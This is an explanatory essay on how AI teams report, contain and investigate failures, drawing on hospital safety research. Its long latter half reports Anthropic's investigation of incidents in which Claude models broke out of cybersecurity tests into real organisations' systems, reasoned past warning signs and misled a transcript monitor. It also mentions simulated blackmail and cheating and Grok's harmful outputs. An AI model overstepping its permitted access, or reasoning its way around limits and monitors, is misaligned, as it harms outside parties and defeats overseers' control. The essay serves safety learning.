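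The few interviewees who favoured reporting suggest which cases warrant a report. One nurse would report a prescription for a hundred times the right dose, even if nobody had given it, because of the harm it could have done. A physician wanted reports whenever two patients with the same surname were side by side, since anyone on the ward could mix them up.

On that basis, the shop could ask for a full record of any failure that might have caused serious harm if nobody had caught it, or that could easily happen to another customer with serious results. Minor failures need only a tally until the same one has occurred, say, five times in a week, at which point it needs a full record. A tally would have quickly revealed the problem with the dry swabs, although no single dry swab was serious enough to report.

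Tallying some mistakes instead of writing a full record for each can save staff many hours. Suppose the shop's bot handles 10,000 chats a month and makes a mistake in 200 of them. If staff caught every mistake and spent ten minutes recording each one, they would need 33 hours a month. If only 40 mistakes need a full record and the other 160 get a ten-second tally, the total drops to about seven hours.

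Some public records also include events that did no harm. The OECD runs a monitor that labels its entries as incidents or hazards. One entry, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), describes research in which a model resorted to blackmail and cheating, but only in simulations. Any legal duty to report serious incidents sets a minimum, so an organisation that wants to learn from near misses will have to set a lower reporting threshold for itself.

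A good threshold can still fail if the person applying it prefers a low count. *Promoting patient safety by monitoring errors* draws on interviews with 20 nurse managers from three hospitals. Their supervisors expected them to discipline nurses who made errors, and also to create a culture in which nurses reported errors. The nurses expected support. Managers caught between these demands sent mixed messages about reporting and kept two sets of error records. They also developed routines for putting potentially harmful errors into categories that didn't require a report.

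The interviews can't establish how common this is, but an AI team could easily do the same. If senior managers judge a product manager by the number of incidents, the bot's false promise of money may end up in the log as a problem with its tone. One safeguard is to have someone outside the team reread a sample of the cases it classed as minor or dismissed as false alarms. The hospital in Hewitt and Chreim's study divided the work similarly. Clinical managers investigated reports locally, physicians judged whether the patient had come to harm, and another group looked for wider problems.

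### Why fewer reports may not mean fewer failures

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that detected drug error rates were higher in hospital units where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager. She had set out to show that better-led units had fewer errors. Trained investigators, working independently of her, spent six months looking for errors in eight units by reading charts, visiting wards and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. The correlation between a unit's detected error rate and its manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

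Edmondson reasoned that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Splitting the errors by how investigators found them supported this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also turned up in the chart review, which depends less on people's willingness to report.

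A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error rates or the survey, visited the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. With one exception, this ranking closely matched their order by error rate. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

Eight units is a very small sample, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be partly chance. Edmondson also accepts that her data can't separate errors made from errors detected. Other research points the opposite way. In the review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, four of the six studies that examined medication errors linked better attitudes to fewer errors. A low count can therefore mean that staff are careful or that they are afraid to report errors.

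Company-wide figures can hide this difference. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson says that openness is a feature of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and varies between wards of the same hospital. One team at a lab may likewise report freely while another stays quiet.

People can also stop reporting because nothing happens when they do. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* analysed comments from 52 healthcare staff who saw shortcomings in how their organisations processed reports. The most frequent complaint, with 19 mentions, was that reports rarely led to concrete changes. Lack of feedback had 12 mentions, and blame or fear of consequences had seven. In *A Qualitative Exploration of the Perspectives on Medication Error Among Healthcare Professionals*, a nurse who had reported an error once or twice never learned what the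 administration did about it. A short reply to each reporter, even one that explains why nothing will change, might keep some of them reporting.

To interpret a falling count, an organisation needs a second measure that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report. The shop could read 1,000 randomly chosen chats each month, much as Edmondson's investigators read charts. In this made-up example, the bot handles 10,000 chats a month and every report concerns a different mistake.

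| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from staff and customers | 80 | 40 |
| Mistakes found in 1,000 random chats | 20 | 24 |
| Estimated mistakes in all 10,000 chats | 200 | 240 |
| Estimated share of mistakes reported | 40% | 17% |

Reporting has collapsed, and the manager should ask why. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the bot had become twice as reliable, but in that case the June sample should have contained about ten mistakes, and 24 is far too many to be chance. The rise from 20 to 24 is small enough to be chance, so the bot may not have got worse.

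Random samples often miss rare failures. If the bot makes one disastrous promise in 10,000 chats, a sample of 1,000 has a 10% chance of including it. To catch rare failures, the shop would do better to search every chat for promises of money and have someone read the matches.

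## Containing the failure without closing the case

Once someone notices a failure, the organisation has to stop it from harming more people, usually before anyone knows the cause. If the shop's bot promised one customer a refund at noon, it may promise ten more by evening, so on the first day a fast measure is better than a thorough one. The fast measure becomes a problem if it is still running weeks later and nobody is looking for the cause.

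### Five first-day measures

The table compares the usual options. A tool here is anything that lets a model do more than write text, such as web search or access to the shop's payment system.

| Measure | How it works | How fast it acts | What it breaks | How it fails later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Changes the instructions the model reads before each request | Minutes to hours | Other behaviour that the same words affect | The model doesn't always comply, or a later edit removes the line |
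| Filter | A separate check blocks certain requests or replies | Hours if one already exists, otherwise days | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Users find wording that it misses |
| Disabling a tool | The model loses one kind of action | Minutes, if engineers built a switch | Every legitimate use of the tool | Staff restore the tool with the fault still there |
| Rollback | Users get an earlier version | About a day for a large service | The newer version's improvements | The next version has the same fault |
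| Withdrawal | Nobody can use the product or feature | Minutes to hours | Everything people used it for | The fault turns up in another product, or the company reopens too early |

Prompt edits are the quickest to make, but their side effects are hard to foresee. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make a wordy new model write less. The line capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After the release, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. It removed the line four days after shipping it, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

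To roll back, a team has to know which change to undo. The 100-word cap was one of three changes that had made Claude Code worse since early March. Each affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. One of the changes, a lower default for how much the model reasons, stayed in place for 34 days. OpenAI could more easily tell what to undo when its model became sycophantic in April 2025, because the trouble began with a single update.

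Withdrawing a feature can hide a fault that has already spread. From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Staff found that an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, accounted for 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and the mentions became rarer. The next model, GPT-5.5, never had the Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins more often again. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a training reward for the Nerdy style, which had favoured creature words, and the habit had spread to responses in other styles.

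### Why it is tempting to stop there

When OpenAI found that reward, GPT-5.5 was already in training. The company removed the reward from future training and added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, to keep the creatures out of its responses. Few people would delay a model because it mentions goblins. But developers have the same incentive to use a workaround for worse faults, because adding a line to a prompt takes minutes and retraining takes weeks or months.

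The edit also gives an immediate, visible result, but one correct rerun is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, and even 50 can mislead. A manager at the shop who types in the question that went wrong and gets a correct answer can still reasonably feel that the matter is settled.

Suppose the bot makes a false promise in 5% of chats about refunds. An engineer adds a line to the prompt, runs the test question 50 times and sees no errors. That would happen about 8% of the time even if the line did nothing. If the line had cut the failure rate to one in 500, the engineer would see no errors about 90% of the time. With 2,000 refund chats a month, that lower rate would mean four false promises instead of 100, which is a large improvement but still leaves some customers with a promise the shop doesn't intend to keep.

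To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the engineer would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. Software can do that easily, but the test questions also have to resemble the ones customers ask.

A rarer failure is also harder to study. Before the edit, an engineer had to look through an average of 20 refund chats to find one example, and afterwards 500. It is therefore worth saving a good set of examples before changing anything.

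### Grok in May 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which also runs as an account on Musk's social network X. Users call it into a public thread by typing its name, so everyone can see its failures.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without asking anyone, Fortune (2025) reported, and the company removed it.

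On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI's statement, which appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt. Someone had bypassed the existing review process, but xAI didn't say who.

The company reversed the edit, which by its account removed the immediate cause. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and add checks so that no employee could change the prompts without review. These checks were aimed at a cause the February and May incidents seem to share, since both times one person changed the prompt without a colleague's approval.

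### Grok in July 2025

Two months later the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025), a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had added disused instructions to the bot's prompt. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

Engineers then experimented with the instructions to find which ones mattered. They identified three, including one that told the bot to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it produced more hate in hateful threads. They deleted the old instructions, replayed the threads that had gone wrong, and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

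In May, a person put unchecked text into the prompt. If this account is right, a software change did the same in July. A review of employees' prompt edits wouldn't necessarily catch old text that a code update switches back on. The monitoring team had a better chance of catching it, but the bot kept running for at least three hours after staff saw the replies.

Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had deliberately told Grok over the 4 July weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". However, the company's technical statement doesn't mention that edit or explain whether it contributed.

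In a post of 12 July, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), Musk said that he had spent hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A month later, xAI's head of legal affairs told members of Congress that the underlying model was unaffected and that the fault lay only in the software connecting it to X, according to a letter obtained by Jewish Insider.

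The two statements are hard to reconcile, although Musk may have been talking about Grok's political answers in general. If the lawyer was right, deleting the old instructions removed the cause, but if Musk was right, the deletion was a workaround and the model would still produce such replies when something else triggered them.

Later events don't settle the question, but they show that the repair was untidy. xAI had removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt, but the prompt of the newly released Grok 4 contained a similar permission, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Grok 4 also had two new faults, which Willison (2025) recorded on 15 July. It sometimes searched for Musk's opinion when users asked for its own, and when they asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Switching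 the bot off had not removed the copies of its posts from the internet. xAI dealt with both faults by changing the prompt again.

### Grok in January 2026

In the third incident, around the new year, X users used Grok to undress real people in photographs. Grok produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, according to DW's *Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?* (2026). At least 23,000 of them were child sexual abuse images, according to a figure cited in Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

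X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers, so fewer people could misuse it, but subscribers still could. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that on 14 January the company said it had blocked everyone on X from using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. X also said it would stop users from generating such images where they are illegal. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the block on edits wasn't working yet.

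All these measures limit who can ask for what, but none requires a change to the image model or to how the company decides what to release. The European Commission, which opened an investigation on 26 January, was interested in how the company makes that decision. According to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, X had not assessed the risks before it built Grok into the platform.

So the January incident doesn't appear to share a direct cause with those in May or July. No rogue edit or forgotten instruction appears in these accounts, and the bot did what users asked. xAI had announced new pre-release checks after July, but either they didn't cover image editing or they failed to prevent the incident. A common cause as broad as "weak pre-release checks" would fit all three incidents, along with almost any other incident at any lab.

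In April, Fernández (2026), an xAI executive, wrote to a US senator about the company's child-safety work. The letter describes fuller reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases, better detection, and monitoring of public conversations with Grok. It doesn't mention retraining or a test that could block a release, but a letter largely about reporting might leave those out.

In June, Canada's privacy commissioner ruled that the deepfakes had broken privacy law and that the company's changes didn't go far enough (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). The same month, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit images still on the Grok platform. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first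 week of December, almost eleven months after X announced its block.

### When patches pile up

The July incident began with instructions that xAI no longer used but hadn't deleted. Li and Zhao call the habit of adding a prohibition after each failure "guardrail accumulation". Their argument is conceptual, and they hypothesize that better incident reviews would lead to fewer such rules, which they leave for others to test. Still, their reasoning and the recent cases point to three drawbacks of the habit.

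Instructions in a prompt can conflict, and the number of pairs that might clash rises from 45 with 10 instructions to 780 with 40. Most pairs are harmless, but the instructions that returned to Grok's prompt in July told the bot both to stay neutral and to reflect the tone of the post, which it couldn't do in an extremist thread.

Workarounds can also cause needless refusals. Li and Zhao point out that a rule that records only when an action is allowed doesn't distinguish cases where the action would be wrong from cases where somebody needs to find out more. Suppose that after the day-45 promise, the shop tells its bot to discuss refunds only if the purchase was clearly within 30 days. The bot will turn away a customer on day 45, as intended, but it will also turn away a customer on day 12 who forgot to give the purchase date, when it should have asked for the date.

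Old rules also become hard to remove because nobody remembers what they prevent. The machine-learning engineers who kept filters on improved models had this problem. Engineers can test a prompt by deleting one line at a time, as Anthropic did, but this can mislead them when two lines prevent the same failure. Deleting either line alone changes nothing, so both look useless, and the failure returns when someone deletes both.

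After the trouble with the 100-word cap, Anthropic said that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also told its developers to limit model-specific instructions to the model they were written for, so that they don't carry over to the next one. These checks slow prompt edits, which is a drawback in an emergency, but a team could make an urgent edit first and run the full tests that night.

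### The case for leaving a workaround in place

Some safety researchers would object to treating workarounds as incomplete fixes. Erik Hollnagel argues that complex work usually goes well because people keep adjusting to conditions the procedures don't cover. The same adjustments sometimes cause accidents, so an organisation that tries to eliminate them may lose much of what keeps it running. David Woods stresses that every system eventually meets events its designers didn't plan for. It then depends on people with enough slack and freedom to improvise, no matter how many old faults have been fixed.

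There is good evidence that people improvise using knowledge that official procedures lack. Li and Zhao cite Julian Orr's study of photocopier technicians, who diagnosed faults partly by swapping stories about past repairs. The stories preserved cases missing from the official manuals. The nurses who left the computer trolley outside an infectious patient's room also knew something the rule didn't allow for.

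This argument applies better to people than to patches. A technician notices when an improvised repair stops working and tries something else, but a line in a prompt stays the same until someone changes it. When xAI's staff switched the bot off in July, they were responding to a failure their tests hadn't anticipated, as Woods describes. The forgotten instructions in the code didn't help them do that. Hollnagel and Woods therefore give an AI team good reason to build off switches, keep skilled people on call and let them act without waiting for permission, but less reason to keep every filter those people added.

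Some workarounds should nevertheless be permanent. The simplest case is a fault too mild to be worth fixing properly. A coding assistant's habit of mentioning goblins might qualify, if one line in the prompt keeps the mentions rare and does no other damage.

In other cases, the failure comes from an ability worth keeping. A model that can remove a stranger from a wedding picture can also edit photographs to make people appear undressed. Training the ability away would prevent both uses, so a filter on requests may be the right long-term answer, provided that it works. Similarly, if an image is legal in one country and illegal in another, a block based on the user's location fits the problem better than retraining a model that serves both countries.

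### An owner, an expiry date and an open question

A permanent workaround should be the result of a decision, and most aren't. Giving every containment measure an owner, an expiry date and an open question about the cause of the failure can force that decision. For the shop's refund line, the entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Prompt line: "Never tell a customer that a refund is on its way" |
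| Owner | The product manager for the chatbot, by name |
| Expiry date | 30 days from now, or the day the shop changes models if that is sooner |
| Open question | Does the bot still promise refunds on day 45 if the prompt contains only the current policy? |

The owner should be one person, because people on a team can easily assume that somebody else is dealing with the failure. If the owner leaves, a manager names a new one. This would also have protected the shop from the colleague who tidied the prompt and deleted a line that seemed to have no purpose.

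When a measure expires, it should come up for review rather than be deleted automatically. Otherwise, a block on child abuse images could lapse because its owner was on holiday. At the review, the owner runs the recorded case without the line, in a test copy that customers can't reach. If the failure returns, the cause is still there. If the bot originally failed in 5% of such chats, 60 runs without a failure would be good evidence that the failure has become rarer, because at the old rate there would be only about a 5% chance of that result. The owner can then remove the line and watch the real chats for a while.

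A lack of complaints isn't enough for a workaround to pass the review, because people may have stopped reporting. The owner may renew the workaround, but should give a reason each time. After a second renewal, someone outside the team should decide whether to pay for a deeper fix or accept the workaround permanently. Reviews take time, so a team with 40 workarounds might start with those that could hide serious harm and wait a year to review the trivial ones.

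The open question should be one that somebody can answer. "Why does the bot invent refunds?" could go unanswered for months. An engineer can answer the question in the table in an afternoon by running the same chat with the old policy documents removed. If the bot stops promising refunds, the product team can fix the cause itself. If it continues, the shop has a reason to look further and a repeatable example to send to the lab.

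## Finding the cause and choosing how deep the fix should go

Suppose the shop's engineer runs the test without the old policy documents, and the bot stops promising refunds. Deleting the documents will prevent this mistake. But somebody left them there when the refund period changed, and the same thing may happen when the next policy changes. If nobody at the shop has the job of removing old policies, giving someone that job will prevent more failures than deleting these documents.

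Root cause analysis is a structured way of asking such questions. After a serious event, a small team reconstructs what happened, asks why at each step, and recommends changes. Hospitals adopted the method from industry, and their best-known guidance is *RCA2* (2015), from the National Patient Safety Foundation, a US nonprofit. The second A stands for "actions", because an analysis protects patients only if it leads to changes. When a team finds a human error or a violated procedure, *RCA2* requires it to find what led to that as well. For example, if a nurse picked the wrong drug, the team might find that the pharmacy stocked two drugs in near-identical vials on one shelf.

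### Stronger and weaker fixes

*RCA2* also ranks fixes in an action hierarchy, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed for its hospitals. A fix ranks higher the less it relies on people remembering to do the right thing. For example, a connector that fits only the correct tube protects the patient even if an exhausted nurse forgets a memo about tubes. Under the guidance, every team should recommend at least one action from the top two levels. The last column of the table gives rough equivalents for AI.

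| Level | Hospital examples | Rough AI equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Equipment that makes the error impossible, a simpler process, changes to the building | Cutting a test machine's network connection; sending every refund question to a person |
| Intermediate | Checklists, software changes, more staff, fewer distractions | An automatic filter; a monitor that can end a run |
| Weaker | Training, warnings, new policies, double checks | A new line in the prompt; a notice to users; a second model that checks the first |

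Hospitals mostly choose fixes from the lower rows. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert et al., 2018) graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in Victoria, Australia. It rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak, and 72% of the analyses contained no strong recommendation. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 analyses from eight years at one US hospital system. Training was the most common type of solution, at 20%, and reinforcing an existing policy made up another 15%. The same types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses.

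Neither study measured whether strong recommendations prevented more harm than weak ones, so the hierarchy still rests largely on engineering experience. Review teams understandably prefer weak actions, since a ward's team can write a policy this week but can't redesign an infusion pump.

### Where the ranking misleads about AI

The most obvious trouble is that "training" means different things for staff and for models. Training staff ranks low because people forget, new people arrive, and the hazard that led to the last nurse's mistake is still there. Retraining a model changes every copy of it and the change doesn't fade, so on those grounds alone it would rank near the top. However, it needs much more checking than a connector that fits only one tube, because a lab can't specify exactly what a model will learn, and retraining may miss the fault or create another.

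Hospital software ranks in the middle partly because a person still does most of the work around it. In an AI product, almost every possible fix is a software change, so the label "software" doesn't separate good fixes from poor ones. A second model that reads the first one's replies is also software, but it works like a colleague's double check, and the argument that misled the first model can mislead the second.

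A barrier is also less dependable when an agent searches for ways past it. A nurse using a tube connector wants to finish a task, whereas a model in a sealed test environment may try thousands of approaches without getting tired, and it needs only one unknown flaw to get out.

The hierarchy also doesn't show whether a fix addresses the right cause. Deleting the shop's outdated refund policy, for example, looks like a weak action, but it removes the cause. The hierarchy is most useful once the team knows what went wrong, for noticing when every proposed fix is a reminder.

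### The objection to a single root

Some safety researchers think searching for a root cause is a mistake. Richard Cook, an anaesthetist, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that hospitals, power plants and similar systems have many layers of defence, so a disaster requires several small failures to coincide, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. He called attributing an accident to one root cause "fundamentally wrong". These systems always contain some faults, so an investigator who looks hard at any accident will find one nearby and may mistake it for the explanation.

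In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), Sidney Dekker argues that a chain of causes can be traced back indefinitely, so investigators choose where to stop. They tend to stop at something they can name and are able to fix. He advises them to reconstruct the situation as it looked to the people in it, without hindsight, until their actions make sense. If another competent nurse would have picked up the same vial, disciplining the nurse who did won't help the next patient.

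*RCA2* concedes much of this. It says the name "root cause analysis" wrongly implies a single cause, and it asks for contributing factors in the plural. The remaining disagreement is about what to do with a long list of factors. A manager given twenty unranked conditions has no reason to change any particular one, and some failures are simple. A sensible compromise is to list the conditions, ask whether the failure would have happened without each one, and fix those most likely to contribute to other failures.

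An investigator can often test whether an AI model's failure would have happened without a suspected cause, by restoring the model to a point just before the failure, changing one thing and letting it continue. In a hospital, investigators usually can't rerun the incident and have to reason about what would have happened.

### Anthropic's explanation in July

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. It began the search on 23 July 2026, stopped all such tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. It published its account on 30 July.

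Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated network. In six runs, Claude models instead gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that had built the tests.

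Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developer intends.) In Anthropic's view, the models attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. In the reasoning they wrote as they worked, the models kept describing the internet as simulated, which supported this view. The newest of the three models also stopped when it recognised that a target was real, which gave Anthropic "cautious optimism".

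Anthropic's planned fixes matched the explanation. It would check every route to the internet before a test, monitor runs continuously, and demand more of its vendors. It also said that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed, and that it would work on this in training. But the report focused on containment, and some readers drew the same lesson. *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar's post for the security company Sophos, treated the incidents as another reason to follow long-established security basics.

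Patient-safety investigators might have approved of this account because it attributed the incident to the conditions around the worker. Those conditions are usually the deeper explanation in a hospital, but they can be the shallower one for an AI lab, since the lab also made the model doing the work and can change how it behaves.

### What changed the company's mind

On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and revised its explanation of the others. It now blamed two faults in the models as well as the open connection. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could do harm. An interim post on 31 August had already named both faults but had not settled how much the models had understood.

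The July explanation depended on a claim about what Claude believed, and Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have inferred this solely from what Claude wrote. To test the claim, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real at only 1% of its steps. The model could recognise the signs but seldom did so during the task.

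If a mistaken belief was driving the behaviour, as the July account held, correcting the belief should have stopped it. The researchers replayed the episode from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its most harmful plan, adding signs that the systems were real. In 88% of replays, the model then wrote that the target might be real, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the test about 45% of the time, the same as before. This is the strongest evidence against the July account.

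A blunter message did work. When the data included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original route in every replay, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. In its reasoning, it identified the target as a real company but treated the company as a willing part of the exercise. Evidence that the business had existed for years barely changed how often it engaged the real system (67% of replays, compared with 69% without that evidence). A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Making models better at telling real systems from simulated ones would therefore have done little to prevent this incident.

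The replays also undermined the most hopeful finding in the July report. The newest model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays that began where it had originally stopped on its own. If each further ten steps carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of these runs would end within about 120 steps. But if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, some runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

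These experiments are limited because the researchers edited transcripts, started replays partway through runs in which the model might already have been misbehaving, and relied on other models to grade most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage. It also used tools meant to read a model's internal state. The results suggested that Mythos 5 may have had doubts it never wrote down, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive.

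Here the benign explanation came first and closer study weakened it, which is unusual. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns that a bad action alone doesn't prove misalignment, and that researchers who looked further into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

### A comparison with the connection left on

Another incident that summer provides a rough check on whether the open connection explains what happened. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had also given Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise, but had deliberately turned on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%).

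Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total covers many tasks and several models, and probably includes many runs in which the model never found an open connection. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves once it has found one. The AISI figure is a better guide to that, though it comes from a different task and a small number of runs.

After its incident, AISI (2026) strengthened its test environments on the principle that they must prevent harm however a model behaves, and then separately studied why the model had behaved as it did. Anthropic took a similar position in September. It still believes that sealed environments would have prevented its four incidents, but it also wants models that behave properly when a seal fails.

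### Conditions that neither explanation covers

The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the task. It tried to end the exercise, but another configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times before the session ended, and in the meantime it got into an outside organisation's system.

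Recklessness doesn't fully explain a model that tries eight times to quit. The missing exit seems to be a separate factor, and Anthropic's replays of another incident support this. In that incident, the newest model's target had also disappeared partway through its task. In every replay from that point, the model stopped within four steps when researchers gave it a permitted way to do so without penalty. A working exit is easy to provide and would help with many tasks besides cybersecurity tests.

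The prompts had also never defined which systems were in scope. Replays with an added reminder of the limits show why reminders rank low in the action hierarchy. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% when one step of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three steps did. These runs lasted for hundreds or thousands of steps, so a sentence at the start of the prompt might do little by the end. Even so, the model never stopped in replays without a reminder, and Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state the limits in every prompt. It asks for instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access may turn out to be false.

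Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which used a Claude model to review transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers hid the model's written reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated, much as it had with the investigators in July. A newer monitor that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

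### Following the cause into training

"Biased reasoning" describes a fault but not its origin. Under *RCA2*, it still needs a preceding cause, so Anthropic searched its training records.

Anthropic found no single cause. Milder examples did occur in training, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically within the rules. But they fell from 3.4% of training episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0% late, a decline one would not expect if the rewards were steadily reinforcing the habit. Anthropic also suggests that because so many training tasks are simulations, its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure.

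Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on tasks meant to teach limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. The second was trained without those tasks, and was also trained to ask fewer unnecessary questions. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version, but now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake, made on imperfect information, that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

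A follow-up experiment supports this. Researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The comparison covers only simulated scenarios, and it shows that the tasks help but not that a lack of them caused the fault.

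Cook would probably say that such an investigation should end this way. The open connection, the misleading prompt, the impossible task and the choice of version all contributed, and each calls for different work.

| Explanation | Fix it implies | What that fix leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The test had an open internet connection | Isolate the environment and check it before every run | The same behaviour wherever a model has internet access for good reason |
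| The prompt gave false information and no limits | State the scope as instructions | Instructions that lose force during a long task |
| The model couldn't complete or leave the task | Check that tasks are solvable and provide a working exit | A model that carries on without using the exit |
| The model reasoned its way past warning signs | Train on tasks that reward stopping, and test for the fault | Whatever led the lab to release a model with it |
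| The lab preferred the more usable version | Change how it weighs alignment results before a release | Faults that its tests don't detect |

### What METR was engaged to examine

Anthropic was investigating its own product, so it had an interest in the answer. It engaged METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents independently. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

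METR set out its general approach on 28 July, two days before Anthropic's first report, in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish how a model's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. It also wants them to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the root causes, which a company may be reluctant to ask once it has announced those remedies.

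Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, before METR had reported anything, when they came across a set that the July search had missed. That set included the fourth incident.

### Questions that separate a surface cause from a deeper one

To judge how deep a cause is, an investigator can ask whether the failure would still happen elsewhere if that cause were removed. Sealing Irregular's test environment would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents but not the one at AISI, where nobody had left a connection open by accident. The open connection at Irregular was therefore a real cause, but a shallower one than the model's behaviour.

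Investigators should also check whether changing the supposed cause changes the outcome. Stronger evidence that the systems were real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but left its actions largely unchanged. For Opus 4.7, clearer limits on its permission made a large difference. The July report had explained the two incidents in much the same way, but this check produced different results for each.

If an explanation relies on the account of whoever was involved, the investigator needs a second source, because nurses may misremember a busy shift, and a model's written reasoning may leave out or misrepresent what led to an action.

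Reassuring evidence deserves the same scrutiny as bad news. Replays showed that one model rarely decided to stop, although its decision to stop had looked like progress in July.

Anthropic says its wish to disclose quickly limited its early analysis. It found its first three incidents within a day and published within a week. Speed was justified because outside organisations needed to know that someone had entered their systems. Anthropic did describe the July report as its current understanding, but it could have offered the operational explanation as one possibility to test.

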